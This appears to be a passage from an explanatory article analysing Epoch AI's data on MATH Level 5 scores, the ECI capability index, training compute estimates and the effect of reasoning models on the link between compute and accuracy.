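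A curve with a difficulty of 129 and a slope of 0.2, applied to the ECI values that Epoch AI published in 2025, roughly matches the measured MATH Level 5 scores. The difficulty and slope are not Epoch's estimates.

| Model | ECI | Score on the rough curve | Epoch's measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 122.2 | 20% | 21% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.4 | 47% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 135.4 | 78% | 81% |
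| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 98.5% | 98.1% |

In September 2026 Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra, then the leading model, an ECI of 166. On this curve it would score 99.9%. It leads GPT-5 by 16 ECI points, which would raise accuracy by only about 1.4 percentage points, or 19 questions. Starting from GPT-4, a 16-point ECI gain would raise the score from 20% to 86%.

MATH Level 5 distinguishes older models better than harder tests do. GPT-4, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B all scored 1% on the mock AIME, which therefore can't rank them, but they scored 21%, 18% and 8% on MATH Level 5. Without easier tests like this one, Epoch would have much less evidence for ranking the models of 2023 and 2024, and therefore for measuring how much newer models have improved.

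The formula also implies that scores near 100% measure a model's ECI less precisely. Accuracy rises by αp(1 − p) per ECI point, where p is the score and α is the slope. With a slope of 0.2, that is 5 percentage points at a score of 50%, but only 0.4 at 98%. Epoch assumes that the noise in a score also shrinks near 0% and 100%, but more slowly, in proportion to √(p(1 − p)). A score of 98% therefore measures ECI about 3.6 times less precisely than a score of 50%.

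Errors in the answer key make this worse. When Epoch knows a test's error rate, it rescales scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100%. If 1.5% of the Level 5 answers were wrong, GPT-5's 98.1% would become 99.6%, which alone would raise it by about 8 ECI points on the rough curve. The same correction would raise GPT-4o by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points.

Epoch partly guards against this by requiring each model in the index to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. GPT-4's 21% on MATH Level 5 counts towards the four. GPT-5's 98% is too high to count, but Epoch still includes it in the calculation once GPT-5 has qualified on other tests.

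A single general scale can obscure how good a model is at a particular subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130, which corresponds to a score of about 55% on the rough curve, but its June 2024 version scored 46%. Epoch has found that Claude models tend to do worse at mathematics, and better at software engineering, than their general ECI would suggest. A MATH Level 5 score can thus help to place an older model on the general scale, but the model's ECI is a poor substitute for that score as a measure of its mathematical ability.

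## How Epoch AI relates scores to training compute

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on MATH Level 5. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, puts the gain at about 17 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, or about 5 points per doubling. On GPQA Diamond, the gain is about 12 points per tenfold increase, but only above 10²⁴ FLOP. Most models below that level score little or no better than random guessing.

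Denain says the MATH trend is much noisier than the GPQA trend. The 17 points are an average over many models and a poor basis for predicting any one model's score.

### How Epoch estimates training compute

Few developers publish the compute behind a model, so Epoch usually has to estimate it. If it knows the model's size and the amount of training text, it uses this formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

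A token is a word or part of a word. The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the token and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust the parameter. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's paper gives the same figure.

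Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and Epoch AI counts only that fraction when estimating training compute. DeepSeek-V2.5 uses 21 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.2 trillion tokens, which gives 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' maximum speed and the utilisation (the share of that maximum the training run achieved). Llama 3 70B allows both calculations. Its training took 6.4 million chip-hours on chips that can each perform up to 990 trillion operations a second, and Epoch assumed 43% utilisation, which gives 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than 50% higher than the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP given by the formula based on parameters and tokens, even though the model is well documented. Epoch used the geometric mean of the two, 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

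Compute estimates for closed models are less reliable. For GPT-4, Epoch gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, and calls this a rough estimate based on much less information than it has for most systems. The top of the interval is more than five times the bottom, which corresponds to a difference of 12 points of accuracy at 17 points per tenfold increase in compute.

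For Mistral Large, Epoch started from reported spending of less than €20 million. It used the full €20 million, assumed a price of €1.90 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation, and arrived at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The price came from a social media post that relied on a guess about which cloud provider Mistral had used. Assuming 40% utilisation instead would raise the estimate by a third.

### A fit to the published data

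The table accompanying Epoch's finding has MATH Level 5 scores for 42 models, but compute figures for only 12 of them. The last column below comes from a new calculation, not from Epoch. It uses a straight line fitted by least squares to these 12 models' accuracy and the base-10 logarithm of their compute.

| Model | Release | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Accuracy | Accuracy on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
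| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.43 | 18% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 0.72 | 8% | 22% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | February 2024 | 1.3 | 19% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | September 2024 | 1.8 | 46% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 2.1 | 23% | 27% |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 | 43% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 | 58% | 33% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 7.9 | 22% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 7.9 | 39% | 33% |
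| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 11 | 21% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 21 | 21% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 38 | 45% | 40% |

The line rises by 10.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 7.4. Its R² is 0.17, so compute accounts for only 17% of the variation in scores. The 95% interval for the slope runs from −6 to 27 points, so the data are consistent with both Denain's 17 points and no relationship. Removing GPT-4 alone raises the slope to 14.5 points, with a standard error of 7.7.

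This table can't reproduce the 17 points because it stops at October 2024, and Denain's text discusses later models, including DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3. The GPQA half of the table doesn't match Denain's result either, for the same reason. A line through its 14 models at or above 10²⁴ FLOP rises by only about 4 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with Denain's 12. Some scores have also changed. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 53% in the early table but 57% on the page for Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3*.

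The table supports the remark about noise, since individual scores typically differ from the fitted line by about 15 points on MATH Level 5, compared with about 6 on GPQA Diamond.

### Separating compute from release date

All five models released before June 2024 score below the fitted line, and all five models above it came out between June and September. This suggests adding release date to the fit, which raises R² from 0.17 to 0.65. A tenfold increase in compute then predicts a score about 15 points higher, and each month of later release adds 2.6 points at the same compute. Without GPT-4, these figures become 11 and 4.5. Twelve models are too few to estimate two effects precisely, but release date matters a lot with or without GPT-4.

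The largest AI training runs have grown over time, so a slope that ignores dates can overstate the effect of compute by including gains from better methods developed in the same years. In this small table, the bias runs the other way because GPT-4 is the oldest model and the second largest. The bias could run either way in Denain's larger sample, which includes recent models that did well with modest compute.

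Another way to hold methods roughly constant is to compare two sizes of the same model.

- **Llama 3.** Accuracy rises from 8% to 22% between the 8B and 70B versions, or 13 points per tenfold increase in compute.
- **Llama 3.1.** It rises from 39% to 45% between the 70B and 405B versions, or 9 points per tenfold increase.
- **Gemma 2.** It rises from 18% to 23% between the 9B and 27B versions, or 7 points per tenfold increase.

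All three figures are below 17. With only three pairs, this is weak evidence that part of the 17 points comes from something other than compute.

### Equal compute, very different scores

Three models in the table each used about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3 70B scored 22% in April 2024, Llama 3.1 70B 39% in July and Qwen2.5-72B 58% in September. Scores rose 36 points in five months with no increase in compute. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same gain from compute alone would have taken about 130 times as much. DeepSeek-V2.5 scored a point higher than Llama 3.1 405B with about a twentieth of the compute.

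The gap between the two Llama models is the least certain part of this comparison. Epoch lists the same compute for both but shows no calculation for Llama 3.1 70B. The test settings also differed, and on Hugging Face's leaderboard the two models were only 6 points apart.

Denain attributes newer models' better results at the same compute to algorithmic progress, which Epoch uses to mean any change that lets developers reach a given performance with less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "probably a bit of a misnomer", because most of the gain may come from better data. Developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and often synthetic text, written by other models and aimed at the tasks they care about. The article gives Microsoft's Phi series as an example, and Denain also cites Phi-4.

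Distillation can also make a model look unusually efficient, because the student model's compute figure leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Epoch gives no figure for Gemini 1.5 Flash, noting that its training implicitly includes that of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Extra training on mathematics probably explains part of the Qwen models' lead. Qwen2-72B and Llama 3 70B both scored 38% on GPQA Diamond, but on MATH Level 5 Qwen2-72B scored 43% and Llama 3 70B only 22%. Qwen2-72B also used less than half as much compute. An advantage in mathematics but not in science suggests targeted training more than generally better methods. Contamination would produce the same pattern, and there is good evidence of it for a mathematics model in the Qwen family.

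Still, the newer models did improve outside mathematics. An Epoch AI table lists ECI values of 119 for Llama 3 70B, 125 for Llama 3.1 70B and 129 for Qwen2.5-72B. These values are only moderate evidence of broader improvement, because MATH Level 5 is one of the tests behind the index and the interval for Llama 3 70B runs from 94 to 125.

Epoch's scores and compute figures can't show how much each of these explanations contributes.

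### Where the straight line breaks down

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. Starting from Llama 3.1 405B's 45%, a gain of 17 points per tenfold increase would reach 100% at about 1,700 times that model's compute, but the curve has to flatten much earlier. If accuracy follows an S-shaped curve like the one in the ECI formula, and rises by 17 points per tenfold increase when accuracy is 50%, the rate falls to about 6 points at 90% and little more than 1 point at 98%.

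The trend also leaves out many leading models, including OpenAI's o1, because Denain notes that Epoch has no compute estimates for them. Of the six models that scored above 50% in the early table, only Qwen2.5-72B has a compute figure. Ten of the 12 models in the fit have open weights, so the relationship mostly describes models from developers who publish details of their training. It may not hold for models from OpenAI or Anthropic, or for Google's Gemini models.

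Errors in the compute estimates also tend to flatten a fitted slope. If every estimate were as uncertain as the one for GPT-4, the true slope would be steeper than the fitted one, probably by less than a fifth, which is small compared with the standard error.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models weaken the link between training compute and scores because they gain a lot of accuracy from a small amount of extra training and from computation at answer time, which isn't included in training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) tried to measure this gain on MATH Level 5, GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME by estimating how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

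The method fits an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of one model family, such as OpenAI's GPT models. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divides that by the ordinary model's compute. The central estimate of this ratio was about 10, within a range from 1 to 100. The actual increase in training compute from the ordinary model to the reasoning model was most likely below 20%.

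Denain's straight line would give a very different estimate, almost 600 times the compute, because o1 scored 47 points higher than GPT-4o (95% versus 48%) and the line rises 17 points per tenfold increase in compute. The GPT curve is evidently much steeper, probably partly because newer GPT models also had better methods, whose effect the curve attributes to compute. Epoch acknowledges this problem and says it could lead to underestimating the gain from reasoning. Estimates of how much compute an innovation is worth therefore depend heavily on which models are used to fit the curve.

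Some of the gain comes from longer answers. In Epoch AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that number by another 10 to 20. From these results, Epoch estimated that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. The estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Epoch considers plausible but can't confirm.

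DeepSeek's models show the size of the effect on MATH Level 5. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model released in December 2024, scored 65%. The original R1, released a month later, scored 93%, and its May 2025 update scored 97%, according to Epoch AI's page *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)*. Epoch puts the May version's training compute at 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half that of Llama 3 70B, which scored 22%.

The 28-point gap between V3 and the original R1 is only a rough measure of what reasoning training adds. DeepSeek had partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1, so V3 had already gained something from reasoning training. R1's training also included fine-tuning on worked examples, which may not count as reasoning training. For these reasons, and because Epoch had too few DeepSeek models to fit a curve, it didn't calculate a compute equivalent for this pair.

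### Compute and the ECI

Because a single test saturates, Epoch has since related compute to general capability instead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses this equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is capability (as in the ECI formula), F is training compute, k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To separate the two effects, the researchers first estimated k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since each generation was trained with a single recipe. They then held k fixed and measured how fast b had risen among leading models, excluding distilled ones.

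The average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units on the paper's scale. That is roughly 9 ECI points when the two scales are matched at Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

The factor of 6 is very uncertain. The estimate is 4 from the Llama 2 models alone and 20 from the Llama 3.1 models alone, and the full range is 1 to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. In early 2026, Epoch AI gave a best guess of 10 times a year with post-training included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

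The 12-model fit to MATH Level 5 implies a much faster rate. In that fit, a release date one year later was associated with a score about 32 points higher, the same gain as from a 140-fold increase in compute. Twelve models are too few to give a reliable rate, but faster progress in mathematics would be unsurprising. Epoch AI notes that AI companies have put a lot of effort into mathematics, partly because answers are easy to check.

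The equation also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. Epoch AI cites an experiment that suggests otherwise. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If newer methods gain more from scale, no single slope can describe models from different years. But the experiment used far less compute than the models in Epoch AI's table, so the pattern may not hold for those models.

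Training compute differs even more among recent models of similar capability. In a 2026 table from Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both have an ECI of about 147, but Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and DeepSeek-V3.2 used 4.2 × 10²⁴, about 120 times less. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, but an error large enough to close that gap seems very unlikely. A leading model can also use less compute than the one before it. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model with a much lower ECI. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, this was because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the stage that includes reasoning training, and applied it to a smaller model.
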